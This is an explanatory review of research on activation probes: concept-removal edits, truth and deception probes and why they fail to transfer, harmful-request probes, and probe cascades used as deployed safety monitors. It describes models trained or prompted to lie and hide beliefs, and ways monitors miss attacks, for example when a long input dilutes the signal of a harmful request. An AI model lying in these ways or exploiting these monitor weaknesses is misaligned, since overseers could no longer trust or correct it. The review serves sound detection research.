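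These figures come from an early version of the study, which covered only BERT. In a revised version, Canby and colleagues (2025) added GPT-2 and three Pythia models. They concluded that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones, so AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layer may be an exception. They also no longer list the advantage of counterfactual edits over removal among their main findings. In both versions, they found the trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and that more complete edits had a greater effect on behaviour.

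BERT's behaviour gives the most direct evidence that it uses its representation of number. Before any edit, it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.6% of the test sentences. Applying AlterRep to the last layer reduced this almost to zero at most edit strengths. If the edit had only damaged the activations, accuracy would probably have been near 50%, the level of chance. Accuracy near zero means that BERT systematically favoured the verb form that agreed with the edited number, as expected if its final step uses the representation that AlterRep changed.

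### Validation probes are probes too

These scores depend on probing, the method whose reliability is in question. A validation probe might detect features that merely accompany the concept, or miss part of the concept.

As a precaution, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a sample in which the subject's number and the other noun's number were independent, so knowing one did not help predict the other. The methods ranked in much the same order with linear and nonlinear validation probes. On unedited activations from the last layer, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject's number and 88.4% accurate for the other noun's.

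None of this guarantees that the probes are accurate on edited activations, which are not in their training data. The problem is limited for counterfactual edits, because the result is supposed to resemble an ordinary activation with the other value, but it is more serious for removal. If an edit removes everything a linear validation probe uses, the probe's score is the same for every sentence. If 70% of the training sentences had singular subjects and the score reflects this, the probe will give singular a probability of 0.7 every time. By the formula above, the edit's completeness would be only 0.6, even though the probe could no longer distinguish singular from plural.

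Canby and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are the right target because a network with no information about a concept should not favour either value. They do not train the validation probes on edited activations because the frozen network cannot adapt to them either. That is a good reason not to use an audit classifier here, but the constant in a probe's formula still doesn't measure what the network encodes. Canby and colleagues themselves suggest that removal may have scored badly because the edited activations were unlike those the validation probes were trained on.

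INLP and R-LACE also scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity when the validation probes were linear rather than nonlinear. Selectivity was measured on only one other concept, so an edit could have damaged tense or word meaning without lowering its selectivity score.

The link between completeness and behaviour partly answers the objection, because the researchers measured BERT's verb predictions without a probe. If completeness were unrelated to the information BERT uses, we would not expect more complete edits to change more of those predictions. This supports using validation probes to compare counterfactual edits, but it does not show that INLP's completeness of 0.33 means two thirds of the concept remained.

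### The parts of a truth probe that affect answers

A model may not use everything that contributes to a probe's score, even if changing activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

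They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ in an activation h, a probe with weights w gives the score

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them using the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in a feature's strength would affect the answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, many more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not among the 100 with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

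They then told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly and removed different sets of features from layer 20 by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation for each feature. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed 13% of its answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False".

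The researchers selected shared features partly by their estimated effect on the answer, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed more answers. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe-only features still had a much greater effect than random ones, so they had some relevance to the model.

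Part of the difference also comes from how the researchers ranked the probe's features. A feature can align closely with the probe but be inactive for most statements, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 17.6% when the ranking also took into account how strongly each feature was active. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features matter, and combining them with the activations gives a better one.

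It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, without making the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True". But the model was told to answer incorrectly, so if it followed that instruction, it should have answered "False" to statements it represented as true. Removing features that represent truth should therefore produce fewer "False" answers. The result is at least as consistent with features that favour the answer "True" as with features that represent whether the statement is true.

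The main experiment covers one probe, one layer of one model, and one deceptive instruction. The autoencoder also reproduces the activations imperfectly, so its features may not capture all the information that the probe and the model use.

### Activations that no sentence produces

English sentences have singular or plural subjects, so removing grammatical number from an activation creates one that no sentence produces. Such activations never occur in training, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it handles real sentences.

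Suppose part of an activation is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the next layer uses only its square. The square is 1 for every real sentence, so the network's output cannot depend on grammatical number through this part of the activation. If the two values are equally common, LEACE replaces both with their mean, 0. The square is then also 0, a value that never occurs in normal use, so the output may change. A researcher who saw that change would wrongly conclude that the network uses number. Removing random directions for comparison would probably not reveal the mistake, because in a space of 768 dimensions a random direction barely overlaps the one that encodes number.

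A counterfactual edit that swaps 1 and −1 gives the right answer here, because the square and therefore the output stay the same. But if the edit is too strong and replaces 1 with −3, the next layer receives a square of 9, and the problem returns. Counterfactual edits are safer than removal only if they keep activations within their usual range. Checking that the output still makes sense, as Tiwari and colleagues did, can rule out a complete breakdown but not a mistake of this kind.

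An intervention directly shows only that the later layers respond to the change in the activations. We have to infer that they use the concept, and this inference is strongest when the response is the one we would expect if they did. BERT's switch from correct to incorrect verb forms is this kind of evidence for its use of grammatical number. The rise in LLaMA's loss after scrubbing is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage would raise the loss.

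Another approach is the interchange intervention, in which researchers replace part of the activation for one input with the corresponding part from another. To test grammatical number, they could use "the boy with the keys" and "the boys with the keys", which differ only in that concept. Both activations come from real sentences, so the transplanted part has values that the network normally produces, although the resulting combination may be one that never occurs normally. The method requires closely matched pairs of inputs, but Canby and colleagues point out that the edits they tested don't need such pairs.

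## Transfer tests of probes as detectors

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it on another to find out whether it will work as a detector on new kinds of data.

Suppose a probe for lies has an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset and 0.55 on a different dataset. The training set may be confounded. If every lie in it followed an instruction to deceive, for example, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. The model may also represent lying differently in the new setting, or the new labels may be wrong. These problems require different remedies but can cause the same drop in AUROC.

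### Truth probes and negated statements

Researchers trained early truth probes on short factual statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes could fail on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Spain".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by two directions in the activations. Along one direction, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other direction also separates true from false, but negation reverses it. In this simplified example, each activation has one number for each direction:

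| Statement | True? | Activation | Score of a probe trained on the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The maximum-margin probe trained on the two affirmative statements has weights proportional to (1, 2). It classifies both correctly but gets both negated statements wrong. When trained on all four statements, the probe puts all its weight on the first number and makes no mistakes. The model represents truth consistently in the first number, but the second number also separates the two affirmative statements, so training on them alone doesn't isolate the first.

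Bürger and colleagues built their truth probe around this distinction. Tiwari and colleagues, who removed that probe's features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, cite a 2025 finding by Long and colleagues that representations of truth change when a model follows an instruction to deceive. Training on negated statements therefore solves one transfer problem, but not necessarily others.

### Falsehoods in role-play

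Von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They used system prompts to assign three language models one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each persona answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The same models also answered as ordinary assistants, for a total of 8,916 responses. A probe succeeded if it ranked the factual answers above the false ones.

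In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the assistant's prompt from the persona's. The second version removed that shortcut by placing both answers after the persona's prompt.

Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give one.
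- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the correct answer doesn't.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
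|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
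| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

As the first two rows show, presenting the same statements as chat replies and reading the activation at the end of the reply raised the AUROC on role-play from 0.628 to 0.899. But both probes still ranked nearly every wrong answer above the correct one in the compliance test. The probes had learned to detect something closer to whether a reply does what it should than whether it is true.

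The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added questions to its training data for which the system prompt required the incorrect answer, so the false reply was both compliant and more likely. The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the training data was designed to break those correlations. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence of transfer, because the training data contained no personas.

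MacDiarmid and colleagues caught sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99, using a detector built from a single pair of contrasting answers. This performance didn't carry over to another kind of undesirable behaviour. On role-play with separate prompts, a detector built the same way reached only 0.549.

Even a probe that passes all three confounder tests can be unreliable. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had nearly perfect scores on all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are other confounders they have not identified. The shared-prompt test is somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers inserted truthful answers that a model playing the persona would rarely give.

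### Deception probes

The best-known deception probe, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), was trained on a simpler contrast (tested in the third row of the table above). They placed the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest and trained a linear probe on the resulting activations. The instruction completely determined the label, so the training data could not teach the probe to distinguish a lie from a reply that merely followed an instruction to lie.

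The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match that figure only by copying what appeared to be an error in the released code. The probe averages its token scores over each reply, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-play dataset. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC, but it can change the share of lies caught by more than 20 percentage points.

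Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe on a wider range of lies. They took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for reasons that included pressure and role-play. Across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection tended to be better in more capable models.

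These models lied because a prompt told or encouraged them to. The harder test used 13 models that had learned to hide something through fine-tuning. One group, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and adapted their answers accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. The first is the deception probe. The second is a probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and the third is a classifier that uses the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. These are medians:

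| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the deception probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not. Its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the threshold didn't transfer. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and it separated the hidden behaviours from the control questions poorly. An auditor with some labelled examples of the new behaviour could choose a better threshold, but someone looking for an unknown hidden behaviour wouldn't have those examples.

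A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers kept only lies for which the reasoning stated the hidden belief.

More varied training data did not reliably help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the deception probe on a broader set of honest and dishonest instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for its close predecessor.

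### Who decides that a model is lying

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so labeling a model's reply as a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. Researchers usually infer this from the model's other answers. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of lies by language models, includes several rules for labeling lies this way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses one of them for training: a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The paper tests transfer in three other settings. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer after the user reveals a harmful purpose. In the second, it changes its answer under the same kind of pressure. In the third, it contradicts its usual description of itself.

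Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for the setting in which Llama 3.3 70B changes its multiple-choice answers under pressure. They had another language model review the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed with the marked answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the marked answer is wrong, a reply that differs from it may be honest. Some of the disagreements are probably the reviewing model's mistakes. But if all the disputed lies were honest replies, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the labelled lies, and its measured balanced accuracy would be at most 83%.

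A different problem with fine-tuned models is that they may say false things without lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying if it still represents the sky as blue. But it might have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned to give the reply automatically without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing.

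They tested for such beliefs indirectly. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should translate her "I went" into French as *je suis allée*, not *je suis allé*. An earlier model trained to assume a female user still assumed a man in 23% of such tests. The new models showed the trained assumption in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the next. If anything, these figures understate the belief, because a model could answer some of the questions without using it.

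Verifying a model's belief in this way is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test sets from lies that some method already detects. These test sets omit lies that don't show up in the model's reasoning or other answers. The model's own account can't reliably replace this verification. When asked 22 questions about hidden objectives and its training, the standard Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed four times, including to having a hidden objective.

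In role-play, a probe's measured performance can depend heavily on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled answers by what the ordinary assistant says, because users see the same falsehood whatever persona produced it. Labelling by the persona's beliefs would reverse the labels, since a sincere flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying. When both answers followed the persona's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.328 on Llama. The same scores would give an AUROC of 0.672 with the labels reversed.

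An auditor looking for suspicious behaviour can use a probe that detects something correlated with lying. But to claim that a model doesn't believe it has a harmful goal, the auditor would need a probe that detects the belief itself, and Cooney and colleagues consider current detectors far from supporting such a claim.

### Harmful requests

Labels are easier to check when the concept is in the text itself, as with requests for harmful help. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on other datasets.

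The probes were trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged as harmful in three new datasets.

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

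A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results, because the probes flagged harmful HarmBench prompts less often than harmless Dolly ones. A likely explanation is that the training data paired harm with questions and harmlessness with instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe that learned this pattern would score them as harmless. Training on another set of harmful questions gave somewhat better results, but no probe flagged more than 43.4% of the prompts in either harmful dataset.

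The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in "how to kill a Python process".

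These experiments are good evidence that sentence structure and vocabulary affected the probes' answers. The paper also shows that a classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually scores above 95% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The datasets were therefore easy to separate by wording, although this result alone doesn't show that the probes used it. None of these results shows that the models fail to represent harm, since a probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts with the same form might have found a direction that transfers.

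### When the dataset determines the label

Confounding is most extreme when the examples for each label come from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, treating one as a test of deductive reasoning, one as a test of inductive reasoning and one as a test of abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it could equally well have been identifying the benchmark.

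The researchers used regression to remove from each activation whatever could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from the format.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Subtracting the part of each activation that is predictable from the source makes the average activation almost the same for every source, and therefore for every type of reasoning. The mathematics behind LEACE implies that linear probes must then perform close to chance, whether the original probe had detected format, reasoning or both. A better design would include each type of reasoning in several formats, then train the probe on some formats and test it on others.

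Sahoo and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning resembled the expected type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing. Pushing activations from one type towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in 20 random directions (p = 0.286). Both results are consistent with the model reasoning in much the same way throughout, but neither is precise enough to rule out real differences. The study does establish that 100% probe accuracy was not evidence of separate types of reasoning.

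### High-stakes conversations

Some probes have transferred much better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical care or investments. They trained the probes only on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

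The researchers tried to avoid the problem that Wang, Wei and colleagues describe. GPT-4o's first attempts at training data relied on certain words to signal high stakes, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial" alone.

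The best probe on the development portions of the new datasets took a weighted average over all the tokens, using learned weights, and had a mean AUROC above 0.95. Probes that used only the last token did consistently worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector misses most cases at the strict thresholds a monitor may need.

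The datasets also made the task easier than it would be in practice. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Manual checks agreed well with the remaining labels, but the tests don't measure how the probe handles the discarded borderline cases.

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new datasets to the training data improved the probe's results, and with larger samples it outperformed the best monitor that used prompting alone. The synthetic data still helped with 256 real examples. McKenzie and colleagues treat the improvement from adding real examples as a measure of the gap between synthetic and real data.

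### Language proficiency across corpora

Several causes of failure can combine, as in a study of language learners. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven language models to predict each writer's proficiency on a five-level scale from beginner to advanced. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages.

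Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises an error by the square of its size, so placing a writer two levels too high counts four times as much as one level too high:

κ = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions) / (total squared error expected by chance)

Here "by chance" means pairing the same predictions and labels at random. Perfect predictions give a kappa of 1, and predictions no better than random pairing give 0. Probes trained on essays from every collection had an average kappa of 0.587 on held-out essays. When the researchers left a whole collection out of training and tested the probes on it, the average fell to 0.379, a drop of about 35%.

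On average, the probes outperformed a classifier that used only the length of the essay and the average lengths of its sentences and words. This advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on an unfamiliar collection, where activations from models with up to 8 billion parameters therefore added little to the three simple measurements.

Confounding is one likely cause. The Italian collection has almost no writers above the middle level, while more than three quarters of one English collection are above it, so a probe can improve its predictions by detecting the language or the essay topic. The collections also assign levels differently. In one, the label is the average of three judges' ratings. In another, it is the level of the writer's course, and in a third, it comes from a ranking based on pairwise comparisons of essays. A probe that measured proficiency perfectly by one of these standards would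 still make errors by the others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan emphasise the confounds, but their leave-one-out test can't separate the effects of confounding from those of differences in rating.

### Few examples and sparse features

Developers who want to detect rare misbehaviour may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour (negatives) but only a handful of misbehaviour (positives). In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B, using either equal numbers of positives and negatives or all the available negatives.

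With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty. One plausible reason is that many negatives give the probe a better estimate of how activations normally vary, which matters most when there are few positives.

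The benefit of the extra email negatives did not clearly transfer to text-message spam, where they raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered recall at 1% false alarms by 0.031. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty synthetic examples for each real one made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for modern language models, so these results provide little evidence about detecting subtle misbehaviour.

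Sparse autoencoders, which Tiwari and colleagues used to split activations into features, might also improve probes, because a probe restricted to a few relevant features might need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns. However, Tiwari and colleagues and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) both report that Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that such probes do not consistently outperform ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim add that this work covered more than 100 datasets and that gains diminished beyond about 512 features. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels for the concept, so it may divide the relevant signal among many features or lose part of it. In the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues studied, the reconstruction from the features had a normalised squared error of 0.21.

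### Telling the causes of failure apart

A low transfer score alone doesn't show what caused it, but three further tests can narrow down the cause. The table shows the expected result of each test if only one cause were present.

| Test | Confounded training set | Different representation | Wrong labels in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the confound in the original training data and retrain | Transfer improves | Transfer stays poor | Transfer stays poor |
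| Train a probe on the new data and test it on the original data | Works | Fails | Usually fails |
| Relabel the new data independently | Little change | Little change | Transfer score rises |

The retraining test is most informative when researchers can guess the confound. Von Klinski and colleagues used it when they added forced wrong answers to the training data. The model and its activations stayed the same, so the improvement on role-play from 0.885 to 0.976 must have come from the probe. The model already represented truth in a way that carried over to personas, but the probe trained on the earlier data had not isolated it. If retraining doesn't help, the model may represent the concept differently, or the researchers may have missed another confound. The reverse test in the second row helps distinguish these two explanations, but only if the new data are not also confounded.

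Saurez and colleagues argue that models should rarely represent the same feature differently in different contexts. They prove that if one fixed linear component reads a feature in every context, the information it reads must always lie in the same subspace. But the theorem assumes that a single linear readout works in every context, which is what a transfer test is meant to check. They also trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to do modular division. In some runs it solved about 95% of the problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% accuracy.

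To find out why detectors failed on models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to behave the same way. The deception probe did badly here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.91 on the varied prompted lies. Fine-tuning was therefore not needed to make the probe fail, and a probe trained on simple facts may never have learned to detect this kind of concealment.

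The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version and an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. It could detect this kind of concealment, so its weaker results on the trained models point to an effect of fine-tuning. The researchers trained a new probe for each model, which rules out an outdated probe as the explanation. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models represent the lie, or taught them to deny the knowledge without representing the denial as false. The models wrote out the hidden belief in their reasoning before denying it, which supports labeling the denials as lies. But they had learned from transcripts containing that same reasoning, so it could be part of the trained response.

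## Probes in deployed systems

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run probes on live traffic to their language models, mainly to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Almost all the published figures on these systems come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check the figures against the traffic.

The main attraction of probes is their low cost. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using a second language model of similar ability to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service. A probe instead reads activations that the deployed model computes anyway.

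### What a monitor needs from a probe

To block requests for malware, a company needs only a probe that scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones, and measured rates of misses and false alarms. It doesn't matter whether the model represents harmfulness or uses it. A probe that detected only vocabulary would be good enough if harmful and harmless requests kept differing in vocabulary, but they didn't in the transfer tests of harmful-request probes.

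The company also decides what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes safeguards that let users search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, where the user is more likely to be an attacker. The safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, blocked both. A probe can help enforce this rule even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

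The correlation does have to last. A probe may stop working when someone optimises inputs, or the model's training, against it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
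| Alarms | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same probe would have an accuracy of 94.5%, and about 99% of its alarms would be real. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

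Some probes have false-alarm rates far above 1%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes for the errors that language models make when they call other software. With thresholds that caught 90% of the errors, probes on the later layers of 70-billion-parameter models had an average false-alarm rate of about 34%. For models with about 8 billion parameters, the average was 50% to 60%. Such errors are probably much more common than cyberattacks, which raises the share of alarms that are real. If one call in ten were wrong, about 23% of the alarms from a probe with a 34% false-alarm rate would be real.

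### Setting the threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes conversations did. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. On one benchmark, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms.

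These two results are compatible. If 7.8% of the negative cases scored above every positive case, and the other negatives scored below them all, the AUROC would be 0.922, but any threshold that kept false alarms to 5% would miss every positive. Gao treats the result as provisional because the study fell short of its minimum of 40 positive cases. Thresholds chosen to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

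Small samples make thresholds hard to set. On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent negative cases for setting one. A probe that raises false alarms on 10% of negative cases would have about a 9% chance of raising none in 23, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of a lower rate. A company with live traffic can estimate the false-alarm rate much more precisely because it has millions of requests, nearly all of them harmless. It knows less about how many harmful requests the probe misses, because such requests are rare and reviewers may never look at the ones that raise no alarm.

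False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If a probe checks an agent at 50 steps, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each, a harmless task has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Gao therefore argues for measuring false alarms per task or request rather than per score.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

If only 0.9% of alarms are real, a company can't reasonably block a user because of a single alarm, but it can use alarms to choose which requests to check further. In the example above, a stronger classifier would need to check only about 1% of the traffic, and that 1% would contain 90 of the 100 harmful requests. Suppose this second classifier also catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the probe's. It would flag 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the final alarms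 would be real.

This arrangement is called a cascade. Its first stage can have a low threshold, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, whereas a request that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. The benefit is smaller if both stages tend to misclassify the same requests.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a cascade in January 2026. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, an outside commentary, called the two designs "strikingly similar". Google's cascade has two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Anthropic's has one threshold and sends every exchange that scores above it to a second classifier.

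### Google's probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because many legitimate security questions closely resemble harmful ones. They trained the probes on one middle layer, using short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer inputs made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

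The table compares four of the probes with a separate language model prompted to do the same job. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
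| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The ordinary linear probe missed almost every attack in a long input because it averages scores across all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000, which is almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

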